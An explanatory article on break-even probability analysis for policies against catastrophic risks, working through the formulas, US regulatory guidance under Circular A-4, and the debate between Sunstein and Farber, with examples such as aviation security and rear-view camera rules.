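# Break-even probability analysis for catastrophic risk policies

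## What a break-even probability is and how to calculate it

Break-even probability analysis is a method for deciding whether to pay for protection against a disaster whose probability no one can confidently estimate. The analyst calculates how probable the disaster would have to be for the policy's expected benefits to equal its cost. Decision-makers then judge whether the real probability is above or below that figure, which is often easier than estimating it.

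Analysts use break-even analysis because the evidence for a policy's cost is very different from the evidence for a catastrophe's probability. They can estimate the budget for screening travellers or stockpiling vaccines fairly well, but there may be no agreed probability for the attack or pandemic. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, points out that the usual techniques assume analysts can quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence. Some catastrophes, such as runaway AI and climate tipping points, have no precedent, and others, such as global pandemics from novel viruses, are extremely rare. Policymakers must still decide whether to spend the money, and delay means going without the protection in the meantime.

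The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2010) classes break-even analysis as a variant of cost-benefit analysis and notes that analysts can use it to solve for any uncertain quantity. In an example from Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits*, the unknown is the value of a sea otter. A project brings $60 million of benefits and $55 million of costs, but it also kills a thousand sea otters. The project breaks even if each otter is worth $5,000, so the official only needs to decide whether an otter is worth more than that. US guidance also calls this method threshold analysis, whatever the unknown is.

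### Expected value and the value of a statistical life

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10. Someone is risk-neutral if they consider that chance as bad as a certain loss of $10. Most people are not risk-neutral about losses that could ruin them, but Stewart and Mueller (2013) observe in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* that governments can absorb such losses more easily and so are normally risk-neutral. A risk-averse government would pay for protection at a lower probability than the formulas below give.

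Cost-benefit analysis expresses a policy's good and bad effects in money and compares the totals. Economists measure the benefits by willingness to pay, meaning what the people affected would give up to have them. If total benefits exceed total costs, those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and still be better off. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains this and adds that the test ignores who gains and who pays.

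For policies that save lives, the main benefit is a lower risk of death, which analysts price using the value of a statistical life (VSL). In the EPA's example, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. The group could expect one fewer death and would pay $10 million in total, so the VSL is $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

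Ten million dollars is a convenient round number, and current official figures are higher. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the US health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. The transportation department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. People disagree about whether a value derived from tiny individual risks still holds when millions might die together.

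### One equation, three unknowns

Stewart and Mueller write the net benefit of a security measure as a product minus a cost:

Net benefit = prL − C

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe without the policy, L is the monetary value of the loss if it happens, r is the fraction of that probability the policy removes, and C is the cost of the policy. The product pL is the expected loss without the policy, and prL is the part of that loss the policy prevents. The policy breaks even when prL = C. Anyone who knows or assumes three of these quantities can solve for the fourth, and there are three common ways to do so.

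| Solved for | Formula | Assumed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability, p* | C/(rL) | C, L and r | How likely must the catastrophe be, given how well the policy works? |
| Break-even risk reduction, Δp* | C/L | C and L | By how much must the policy lower the probability, in absolute terms? |
| Critical risk reduction, r* | C/(pL) | C, L and p | What share of the existing risk must the policy remove? |

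The break-even risk reduction treats the product pr as a single unknown, so it needs the fewest assumptions. The critical risk reduction suits cases where someone has already estimated the risk. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, derive it for a US border rule by dividing the rule's annual cost by the expected annual loss from terrorism, which they take from an insurance industry model. If the result exceeds 1, the rule costs more than the entire loss it is meant to prevent, so it could not be justified even if it prevented all of that loss. They also warn that the result shows only what a regulation needs to achieve. It is not evidence that the regulation will achieve it.

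For simplicity, the equation treats L as fixed, as if a policy could change only the probability of the catastrophe and not its size. Many real policies do some of both. A vaccine stockpile, for example, does little to stop an outbreak from starting but may greatly reduce the deaths. LaTourrette and Willis account for this by defining the risk reduction as a share of the expected loss, which falls whether the policy reduces the probability or the damage.

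### The standard example

If a policy costs $2 billion a year and guards against a catastrophe that would kill one million people, then L is $10 trillion at $10 million per death. Dividing $2 billion by $10 trillion gives a Δp* of 0.0002, so to break even the policy must lower the probability of the catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points a year, or 1 in 5,000. That reduction means 200 fewer expected deaths a year, which at $10 million each comes to $2 billion.

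Now suppose the policy would remove a tenth of the risk. It then pays for itself only if the catastrophe has a probability of at least p* = 0.2% a year, or 1 in 500.

If instead a trusted forecast puts the probability at 1% a year, the analyst can drop the assumption about effectiveness and solve for r*, which comes to 2%. With a forecast of 0.01% a year, r* would be 200%, which means the policy would not be worth $2 billion a year even if it eliminated the danger.

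Each choice of r gives a different p*, and together the pairs form the break-even curve for this policy:

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Break-even probability (p*), per year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| 50% | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |
| 10% | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| 5% | 0.4% (1 in 250) |
| 1% | 2% (1 in 50) |
| 0.1% | 20% (1 in 5) |

On a graph with r along the bottom and p up the side, the break-even curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out. The policy has a positive net benefit at points above the curve and a net loss at points below it.

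The table also shows that a low p* is easy to misread, because p* means little unless r is given with it. A threshold of 1 in 500 a year looks modest only because the analyst assumed that the policy removes a tenth of the risk. If it removes a thousandth, the same policy needs a 20% annual chance of a million deaths to be worth it. An advocate could lower the threshold to 1 in 5,000 by assuming perfect protection, without learning anything new about the danger. And r is often no better known than p, since a disaster that has never happened leaves no record of how well the safeguards against it work.

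Stewart and Mueller deal with this by calculating p* over a grid of assumptions. They consider a repeat of the September 2001 attacks in which hijackers crash one airliner into a building, and their middle estimate of the loss is $50 billion. A secondary barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit when its door opens in flight would cost $13.5 million a year across the US fleet and, on their best estimate, reduce the risk by 5%. The barrier breaks even if the probability of such an attack is about 0.5% a year, or one attack every 200 years. When they vary the loss from $10 billion to $200 billion and the risk reduction from 3% to 15%, p* ranges from 4.5% down to 0.1%.

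Armed air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year, and for a risk reduction of 1% the formula gives a break-even probability of 240%. No probability can exceed 100%, so Stewart and Mueller read this as a rate of 2.4 attacks a year. (For rare events the annual rate and the annual probability are almost equal, so analysts can usually ignore the difference.) They rounded the 1% up from their best estimate of 0.6%, and without the rounding the break-even rate would be about four attacks a year. Even the most favourable assumptions in the grid require a 30% annual chance of attack. The barrier looks worth its cost and the marshals do not across almost the whole grid, so uncertainty about r does not matter much.

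p and r must also share a baseline. The barrier's 5% is the rise in the chance of foiling a hijacking, from 93% with the other layers of security to 98%. In effect, the 0.5% is therefore the yearly probability of an attempt that would succeed if there were no security at all. An equally valid baseline is the hijackings that would get past the other layers. The barrier stops about three-quarters of those, and p* on that baseline is roughly 0.04% a year. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared the second with a count of all attempted hijackings would badly overrate the barrier.

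The cost and the risk reduction used in the calculation must also be for the same measure. Stewart and Mueller consider a package of barriers, twice as many armed pilots and a quarter of the air marshal budget, which reduces the risk by 5.8%. Restoring the full marshal budget adds $900 million a year and raises the reduction to 5.9%. The larger package as a whole breaks even at an attack probability of about 43% a year, which is at least possible, but the extra marshals alone would break even only if there were about 18 attacks a year. Because a calculation for a whole package can obscure an expensive component, it is best to calculate the break-even point for each addition separately.

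### Annual and one-off probabilities

C and p must cover the same period. If the cost is annual, the formula gives an annual probability. If the cost is a single payment for lasting protection, the analyst must either spread it over the years of protection or use the probability for the whole period. The cockpit barriers would cost about $200 million to install and last 20 years. Stewart and Mueller convert that to $13.5 million a year using a discount rate of 3%, which accounts for money being worth less the later it comes. LaTourrette and Willis similarly spread the cost of the border rule over ten years and assume the terrorist threat stays level throughout. If the threat were growing, there would be more loss to prevent, and a smaller risk reduction could justify the rule.

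Other decisions are made only once. A laboratory considering a single dangerous experiment faces one probability for the whole experiment, not a probability per year. If a one-time payment of $2 billion cut a one-time chance of killing a million people by a tenth, p* would again be 0.2%, but in total.

Confusing an annual probability with a cumulative one can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a forecaster gives the catastrophe in the standard example a 10% chance over the next hundred years. If the risk is constant, that is only about 0.1% a year, half the annual p* of 0.2%. Comparing the 10% directly with p* would make the risk look fifty times as high as the policy needs to break even. An annual risk of 0.2% accumulates to about 2% over a decade and 18% over a century, so the forecaster's 10% should be compared with 18%.

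The choice of units can sway people even when the arithmetic is right. Legal Planet notes that people may answer differently when asked whether to spend $5 million to save a thousand otters than when asked whether ten million people should each contribute fifty cents. Similarly, "once in 500 years" and "18% this century" describe the same annual risk but sound different. It is safest to state p* in the same form as the evidence about the real probability.

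### Comparing the figure with a benchmark

That evidence, called the benchmark, can be a forecast, a historical rate, or some other outside indication of how likely the catastrophe is. The comparison is a separate step from the calculation, and Stewart and Mueller leave it to the decision-maker, with advice from experts on the threat. In an example from DHS, officials rejected a security policy because it would have had to cut the probability of attack by a factor of a hundred to break even, which they thought unlikely.

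People can usually agree on a range for the benchmark probability, but not on a single number. Sunstein (2024) calls this bounded uncertainty in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. In the standard example, where p* is 0.2% a year, the policy is worth its cost if the plausible range is 1% to 5%, because every value in that range is above p*. Experts don't need to agree on where in the range the true probability lies. The policy fails if the range is 0.02% to 0.05%, because every value is below p*. The decision stays open only if the range includes values on both sides of p*, such as 0.05% to 1%. Better evidence about the probability could change the choice only in this case, so this is where money for further study is best spent.

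When r is also uncertain, the analyst compares the range of the product pr with the threshold Δp*. If the probability lies between 1% and 5% a year and the policy might remove anywhere from 1% to 10% of it, the reduction in risk lies between 0.01 and 0.5 percentage points a year. The policy breaks even at 0.02 points, so a case that looked settled when r was fixed at 10% is now uncertain. The decision-maker lacks evidence about the policy's effect rather than about the danger.

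If nobody can put any bounds on the probability of a catastrophe, it could be above or below any break-even figure. Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis cannot help in that case, though he thinks such complete uncertainty is rare in regulation.

### What a refusal implies

A break-even probability can also help interpret past decisions. A decision-maker who judges by expected value, accepts the estimates of C, L and r, and still rejects the $2 billion policy is acting as if the catastrophe had a probability below 1 in 500 a year. If she had thought the probability was higher, prL would have exceeded C and she would have accepted the policy. She may never have thought about a number, but her critics can ask whether she would defend the one her choice implies.

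Scholars disagree about how much this inference proves. Sunstein cites the economist Milton Friedman, who followed the statistician L.J. Savage in arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. He contrasts this with the philosopher Jon Elster's remark that being able to elicit such probabilities in every case does not make it rational to act on them. Sunstein adds that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, which hardly shows that the dogs know the odds. The objection seems right in that an implied probability is not evidence about the catastrophe, but such a probability is still a fair test of consistency for an official who claims to weigh expected costs and benefits.

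The official may also refuse because she thinks the policy would remove far less than a tenth of the risk, has a better use for the $2 billion, or faces several catastrophes at once. Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down in the last case, because policies against different catastrophes affect one another's value. Even if each policy would pass its test in isolation, society should not necessarily adopt them all.

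## What US regulatory guidance asks of agencies

The main US government guidance on break-even analysis is in Circular A-4, the manual on regulatory cost-benefit analysis that OMB, the White House budget office, gives to agencies. OMB issued it in September 2003, replaced it in November 2023 and reinstated the 2003 text in February 2025. The 2003 text puts more pressure on agencies to do a break-even analysis, but only the 2023 text explains how to do one for a catastrophe whose probability is unknown.

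### Who must follow Circular A-4

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to weigh costs and benefits. Under the order, an agency should adopt a rule only if it has reasonably determined that the benefits "justify" the costs, unless a statute requires otherwise. The order uses "justify" rather than "exceed" because some benefits and costs are hard to quantify. An agency can therefore defend a rule whose measured benefits fall short of its costs if it can explain why the unmeasured benefits make up the difference.

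OIRA, the office within OMB that reviews rules, checks these analyses. John Graham, who headed OIRA when Circular A-4 first took effect, told other officials in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* that it covers "economically significant" rules, which generally means those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. He also said that OMB may return a rule to the agency if the analysis does not conform. This is the Circular's main sanction, since Executive Order 12866 gives outsiders no right to sue an agency for ignoring it. President Biden's Executive Order 14094 raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records that President Trump revoked that order, and the threshold is $100 million again.

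For three decades, independent commissions did not have to send their rules to OIRA for review. One of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulates a catastrophic risk. Trump extended the review to these commissions in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, and OMB issued interim guidance on the change that April.

Circular A-4 does not cover spending programmes, such as a vaccine stockpile or a telescope that looks for asteroids. OMB has a separate manual for those, Circular A-94, which went through the same reversal. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 version and restored the 1992 version.

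### The 2003 text

In 2003 OMB told agencies that they "should carry out" a threshold analysis whenever effects they could not quantify were likely to be important. The analysis asks how small the value of the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. (If the unquantified effects are costs, it asks how large they could be.)

The answer is a sum of money, not a probability. Suppose the $2 billion policy from the standard example also brings $500 million a year in ordinary benefits that the agency can measure. Protection from the catastrophe, which the agency has not measured, must then be worth at least $1.5 billion a year. The rule makes the $10 trillion loss somewhat less likely but does not save $10 trillion a year, so comparing $1.5 billion with $10 trillion does not show that the rule easily passes.

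To get a probability, the agency has to divide the remaining $1.5 billion by L. When a policy has other benefits worth B, the break-even risk reduction becomes

Δp* = (C − B)/L

which here is 0.015 percentage points a year, or about 1 in 6,700. Without the other benefits it was 1 in 5,000. The agency has solved for the reduction in probability and assumed C, B and L. OMB did not spell out this step in the 2003 passage on threshold analysis.

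In its 2003 guidance on uncertainty, OMB recommended sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see how the results change. It noted that analysts can use this to find "switch points", the values of an input at which net benefits change from positive to negative. A probability is an input, so an agency that solves for the break-even probability p* is following this advice, even though OMB did not mention catastrophes there.

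Under the 2003 text, agencies should also formally quantify uncertainty when a rule's annual effects reach $1 billion. Graham listed this among the most significant changes from earlier guidance. It is hard to do for catastrophic risks, because the rules large enough to require the analysis may be the ones for which nobody has a defensible probability distribution. OMB partly allowed for this by letting agencies ask experts for estimates or, if the science is too uncertain even for that, present several scenarios without saying how likely each one is. Scenarios alone are not enough to decide whether to adopt the rule, but a break-even figure can at least show how likely the worst one would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs.

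### The 2023 revision

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) devotes a section to threshold, or break-even, analysis and two rougher methods, screening and order-of-magnitude analysis. The obligation is weaker than in the 2003 version, because a break-even analysis "may be considered" for inclusion if effects without a monetary value are likely to be important.

OMB describes a case in which an agency can estimate the harm from a type of catastrophic event but not how much a rule would change the event's probability. The agency could then show how much the rule would need to reduce that probability to have positive net benefits. This is the break-even risk reduction, Δp*, for assumed values of C and L.

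OMB also asked agencies to consider when the best choice among several versions of a rule would change, which the 2003 passage did not cover. As with the extra air marshals, the agency must weigh the added cost of a stricter version against the further risk it removes.

OMB distinguishes between effects that are uncertain and effects that are hard to quantify, and whether break-even analysis is the right tool depends partly on this distinction. An effect is uncertain if it may or may not happen but the agency knows something about its probability. OMB wants the agency to use that knowledge in a quantitative analysis of uncertainty. An effect is hard to quantify if, for example, the data do not exist or the science has not advanced far enough. OMB accepts that an effect can be both, and catastrophes usually are. For example, an agency may have a fair idea of how often pandemics occur but no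 data on how much a new laboratory rule would reduce the risk.

In the 2023 text, OMB also considers full compliance "often a reasonable default" when there is no evidence that firms will break a rule. For a catastrophic risk, this default could overstate r. If the standard policy removes 10% of the risk when everyone complies, but only 60% comply and the effect shrinks in proportion, r drops to 6% and p* rises from 0.2% to 0.33% a year. The effect could shrink further if the firms that ignore the rule are also the most dangerous.

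OMB also warns agencies not to imply that they know whether net benefits are positive when they cannot be certain. In footnotes, it refers analysts to articles by Sunstein, who favours deciding by break-even analysis, and by Farber, who has objections to it.

### Two unknowns in the pollution example

OMB illustrates the break-even curve with an imaginary pollution rule that costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths, a benefit valued at $190 million a year, leaving a gap of $10 million. The pollution also causes 100,000 people to miss an average of two days of work or school a year through illness, a total of 200,000 days. The regulating agency does not know what share of those days the rule would prevent, or how much each day is worth.

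The rule breaks even when the share of days prevented, multiplied by 200,000 and by the value of a day, comes to $10 million. Dividing both sides by 200,000 shows that the share multiplied by the value of a day must equal $50. The pairs that OMB lists all satisfy this condition:

| Share of lost days the rule prevents | Value of a day at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100% | $50 |
| 75% | $67 |
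| 50% | $100 |
| 25% | $200 |
| 10% | $500 |

OMB suggests using workers' pay, including taxes and benefits, as a rough value for their time. At $25 an hour, an eight-hour day is worth $200, and the rule breaks even if it prevents a quarter of the lost days. The agency then needs to know only whether the rule is more than 25% effective. Being ill is also unpleasant in itself, so preventing a lost day is probably worth more than $200, which would lower the share the rule must prevent.

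In the break-even curve for a catastrophe, p replaces the value of a day and r replaces the share of days prevented.

The example also shows why OMB's warning about certainty is needed. The $10 million gap is a small difference between two large estimates. If the true value of the prevented deaths were 5% higher, the gap would shrink to $500,000 and the required product would fall from $50 to $2.50. If it were 5% lower, the product would rise to $97.50. An error that most analysts would consider minor can move the curve far, but OMB's table shows a single sharp boundary between success and failure. An agency could show this uncertainty by drawing separate curves for the low and high estimates of the deaths prevented. Rules against catastrophes have the same problem whenever their ordinary benefits nearly cover their costs.

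### Similar methods at the EPA and the UK Treasury

The EPA is less optimistic about working with two unknowns. In the 2010 edition of its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, it considers the method most effective when only one value is missing. Its example is a policy that costs $1 million and prevents cases of an illness that people would pay $200 per case to avoid. The policy must prevent 5,000 cases to break even, and officials then judge whether that is plausible. With two values missing, analysts can draw what the EPA calls a break-even frontier, but it is hard to tell which points on it matter for the decision.

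This is a fair criticism of the break-even curve, which does not show where on the graph the real policy lies. The curve is useful when there is some evidence about at least one of the unknowns, as there was for the value of a day in the pollution example, but there may be no such evidence for an unprecedented catastrophe.

The EPA also suggests a way to test a break-even value that has no direct benchmark. For example, the amount people would pay to avoid an illness should lie between the known values for a milder illness and a more serious one. A similar test works for probabilities. Pandemics that kill at least a million people cannot be more frequent than pandemics that kill at least 100,000. A policy against the larger kind therefore fails if its p* is above the rate for the 100,000 threshold, even though nobody has directly estimated the probability of the larger kind.

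The *Green Book*, the British Treasury's manual for appraising policies, uses the term "switching value" for the value of an input at which the recommended option would change. This is much the same idea as the question OMB added in 2023 about competing versions of a rule.

### The 2025 rescission and what remains in force

Agencies had little time to use the 2023 text, which was in effect for six weeks for most final rules. According to LUMSA's *U.S. Final Circular A-4*, the text applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025 Trump issued the order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 text and reinstate the one from 2003. OMB did so in memorandum M-25-15, which is dated 12 February 2025 on the White House list. Some accounts, including Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*,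 place the rescission in January, probably because they count from Trump's order.

The White House list shows no newer memorandum on Circular A-4 through 24 June 2026. OIRA still required cost-benefit analysis in November 2026, when Speck (2026) reported in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that two tax specialists wanted rules in their field exempted from the requirement.

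An agency writing a rule against a catastrophic risk is therefore again instructed that it "should carry out" a threshold analysis if the unquantified benefits are likely to be important. It no longer has OMB's explanation of how to solve for a change in probability, but the 2003 text doesn't prevent it from doing so, and the advice on switch points supports this approach.

The return to the 2003 text also changes inputs such as the discount rate. OMB's default rate was 2% a year in the 2023 text, while under the 2003 text agencies should report results at both 3% and 7%. The difference matters little if a rule's costs and benefits fall in the same year, but a great deal if the agency pays now to prevent a disaster decades away. A dollar of harm avoided in 30 years is worth 55 cents today at 2%, 41 cents at 3% and 13 cents at 7%, so the break-even probability is about four times as high at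 7% as at 2%.

Two of Trump's 2025 executive orders make it harder to adopt a rule even when its break-even probability is low. According to the EPA's *Executive Order 14192*, the January order tells agencies to repeal at least ten regulations for each new one and limits the total cost of new rules. The limit ignores benefits, so even a rule whose benefits very likely exceed its costs must be offset by savings elsewhere. The order exempts national and homeland security rules, which include much of counterterrorism but not most environmental or public health rules.

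The other order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), concerns how agencies use scientific evidence. Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science* quotes a passage under which agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only if the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. A catastrophe with a 1 in 500 annual probability is arguably highly unlikely, but if it would kill a million people, the expected loss is $20 billion a year. An agency could reply that the catastrophe is plainly pertinent to a rule meant to prevent it, and that a break-even analysis does not assume the catastrophe will happen. The exception for pertinent scenarios seems broad enough for that argument, but a reviewer who dislikes the rule could cite the same passage against it.

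Agencies must also analyse costs and benefits when they repeal a rule, which matters more now that they must find so many to repeal. The break-even calculation is the same in reverse. Repealing the standard policy would save $2 billion a year, so the repeal is worthwhile only if it raises the annual probability of a million deaths by less than 1 in 5,000.

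## Sunstein's case for deciding by break-even analysis and Farber's objections

OMB's guidance presents break-even analysis as one aid to judgment among several. But Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, argues that an agency that cannot quantify a rule's benefits should usually use break-even analysis to decide whether to adopt the rule. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, reviewed rules of this kind as head of OIRA from 2009 to 2012. In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply in the same volume of the *California Law Review*, Farber (2014) doubts that the method improves decisions in the hardest cases.

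### Three ways to discipline the answer

An agency that knows only what a rule costs can always say that the benefits must be at least that large to justify it. Sunstein suggests also looking for a lower or upper bound on the benefits. A bound can settle whether the rule is justified, just as a range for the probability can when it is entirely above or below p*. Businesses reason the same way. A property company that needs more than $800 a month for its new apartments can go ahead if it knows that worse apartments nearby rent for $900.

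The Justice Department also used break-even analysis for its 2012 rule against prison rape. The rule costs about $470 million a year. The department valued preventing the most serious abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 per adult victim and calculated that the rule would break even if it spared 1,671 people a year, less than 1% of all victims. Sunstein approves of the calculation but thinks the department should have explained why it expected the rule to protect at least that many.

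Sunstein's second suggestion, like the EPA's, is that an agency with no bound compare the benefit with effects that already have an accepted value. The value of a statistical life was about $9 million in 2014, so preventing an injury should be worth less than that. The EPA valued avoiding a nonfatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. A rule that breaks even only if avoiding each asthma emergency is worth $2 million would clearly fail.

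When neither approach works, the agency can still offer a "conditional justification", which states the assumptions under which the benefits would justify the costs. Sunstein's appendix lists many real examples. The Food and Drug Administration calculated that calorie labels on restaurant menus would break even if 0.06% of obese adults ate 100 fewer calories a week. A rule on loading and unloading tank trucks would have to achieve much more to break even, preventing about 40% of the relevant incidents at the firms it covered. Sunstein values these statements because other people can challenge the assumptions now and test them later.

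Sometimes officials have no reason to choose one option over another, even with a conditional justification. For these cases Sunstein borrows two terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. To "pick" is to take an option without a reason for preferring it, as people do when finding the best one isn't worth the effort. To "opt" is to make a decision so large that it changes the values one would use to judge it. US law forbids agencies to act arbitrarily, so an agency that picks would normally be in legal trouble.

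### The rear-visibility rule

Sunstein's main example is a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. In 2007 Congress ordered the transportation department to improve drivers' view of the area behind them. It named the law after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old who died when his father accidentally backed over him. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the department, issued the final rule in 2014.

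NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) puts the rule's annual cost at $546 million to $620 million and its quantified benefits at $265 million to $396 million, including 13 to 15 deaths prevented. These figures cover only 27% of new vehicles, because carmakers were already adding cameras voluntarily and NHTSA expected the other 73% to have them by 2018. Costs exceed the quantified benefits by $161 million to $315 million, depending on the equipment and the discount rate. NHTSA argued that the totals left out important benefits, such as sparing parents the experience of killing their own child, but it did not calculate how much those benefits would have to be worth to close the gap.

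Sunstein (2019), in *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis*, attempts that calculation, taking the shortfall as roughly $200 million. If easier driving and parking are worth $20 per car and the rule adds cameras to eight million cars, the convenience is worth $160 million. Some research suggests that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure, and using that value adds $45 million. Together these benefits total $205 million, enough to cover the shortfall without counting the parents' guilt.

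Eight million cars seems too many, because NHTSA assumed annual sales of 16 million vehicles, and 27% of that is about 4.3 million. At $20 each, convenience is worth $86 million, and the rule is still $69 million short of breaking even after the adjustment for children.

A simpler calculation divides the shortfall by the number of vehicles. The rule breaks even if its unquantified benefits are worth about $46 per vehicle, or between $37 and $73 across NHTSA's range. This takes the costs, the quantified benefits and the number of vehicles as given. It seems plausible that a camera provides $46 worth of convenience and reassurance over the life of a car. If the $20 is an annual figure, as Sunstein's wording suggests, convenience alone would cover the $46 within three years. NHTSA had published a similar figure, $65 to $79 per vehicle, with its 2010 proposal. Sunstein finds it "surprising and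 disappointing" that the final rule had no formal break-even analysis.

He later surveyed 403 Americans online about how much money they would want in return for buying a car without a camera. About 56% wanted at least $300, and fewer than 6% would have accepted $50 or less. These answers were hypothetical, and people often ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but $300 is far above $46.

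Sunstein's break-even analysis of this rule checks a decision he had already supported. In 2009 he encouraged NHTSA to consider cameras, over the objections of some of his staff, partly because he expected unquantified benefits to justify the cost. We cannot tell whether a worse break-even figure would have changed his mind, and it might not have changed the rule either. NHTSA believed that the law required cameras because mirrors and sensors did too little to prevent these accidents.

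### When the probability is unknown

NHTSA could use crash records to estimate how many accidents cameras would prevent, but many catastrophes have no comparable records. In one of Sunstein's stylised cases, an agency wants airport scanners that cost $900 million but cannot say how much they would reduce the risk of a terrorist attack. Because one attack could cost far more than $900 million, the agency concludes that the scanners are worthwhile even if the probability of averting an attack is very small.

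The break-even risk reduction, Δp*, depends on the size of the loss. For a $50 billion attack, it is 1.8 percentage points over the period that the $900 million covers. That is a lot to expect from one measure if attacks are rare.

Sunstein's financial example has a much wider range. A rule meant to prevent a financial crisis costs between $300 million and $5 billion, and estimates of the loss from a crisis run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. He assumes C and L and solves for Δp*, though he works through only the most demanding combination. The full set is:

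| Cost of the rule | Crisis costs $150 billion | Crisis costs $3 trillion | Crisis costs $51 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| $5 billion | 1 in 30 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 10,200 |

If the agency could show that the rule lowers the probability of a crisis by 1 in 30, or 3.3 percentage points, the rule would pass the break-even test for every combination in the table. Sunstein acknowledges that sceptics consider such a large effect from a single rule speculative. The agency must then argue about the other combinations, where the break-even reduction can be thousands of times smaller.

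Sunstein says that an agency that issues a rule without knowing how much it reduces the risk is choosing precaution or "relying on a hunch". But he rejects a general presumption against regulating in such cases, since people sensibly buy insurance without knowing the odds.

In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015), Sunstein defends break-even analysis against John Coates, who had argued that financial regulators often know too little for cost-benefit analysis. He replies that it is less than a full cost-benefit analysis but can still test whether a measure would make people better off. With ranges as wide as those in the table, the test will often be inconclusive.

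### Can agencies set reliable bounds?

Farber grants that a range is easier to defend than a single number. But agencies turn to break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to make a point estimate, and he doubts that the same officials can set reliable limits for that range. He lists disasters that agencies failed to anticipate, including airliners used as weapons, blowouts at deep-water oil rigs and a tsunami that caused nuclear meltdowns.

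Farber thinks several biases could make officials set their upper bound too low. One is groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to hold on to a shared view despite contrary evidence, which scholars have described in the Army Corps of Engineers before Hurricane Katrina. People are also too optimistic, give too little weight to losses even in the near future, and would often rather gamble on a large loss than pay a smaller sum to avoid it. Farber expects the same biases at OIRA. Much of its work is restraining agencies it considers overzealous, so its staff may be especially ready to dismiss a poorly quantified risk.

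An agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may also conclude that the risk is negligible, but for rare events such a record is very weak evidence. The policy in the standard example breaks even at an annual catastrophe probability of 1 in 500. Even if the true probability were 1 in 50, ten times as high, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no catastrophe in twenty years.

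Bias can push bounds up as well as down. Farber notes that officials who favour regulation may notice only the evidence that supports it. Sunstein sees the camera law as an example of the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an instance. A bound set just after a shocking death or attack may therefore be too high. Farber's list includes only disasters that agencies missed, so it is not evidence of how often they exaggerate a danger. Still, Farber gives good reason to distrust a narrow range that comes only from the agency's own staff.

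### A small chance of a much larger loss

Farber also warns against basing a decision only on whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. The most likely harm may be well below that point, even though there is a small chance that the actual harm will be far above it.

Suppose the catastrophe in the standard example has an annual probability of 0.2%, so that the $2 billion policy, which removes a tenth of the risk, breaks even at one million deaths. Now suppose the death toll is uncertain:

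| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | Chance of this toll | Policy's expected benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 90% | $0.4 billion |
| 20 million | 10% | $40 billion |
| Average: 2.18 million | | $4.36 billion |

There is a 90% chance that the toll would be a fifth of the break-even level, so an official who asks whether the toll will probably exceed that level would reject the policy. But the average toll is more than twice that level, and the policy's expected benefit exceeds its cost by $2.36 billion a year.

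The same mistake is possible when the probability is uncertain. Suppose the loss is again fixed at one million deaths, and an official is 90% confident that the annual probability is 0.02% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. The weighted average is about 0.52%, well above the p* of 0.2%, even though the true probability is very likely below p*. The official should compare p* with this average, not with the most likely value.

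Farber's objection therefore defeats a "more likely than not" version of break-even analysis but not an expected-value version. Sunstein allows agencies to use expected values when they set bounds, so his proposal can accommodate the objection. But he also suggests looking at how often the benefits may fall below the break-even point, and an agency that looked only at that frequency would make the mistake Farber describes.

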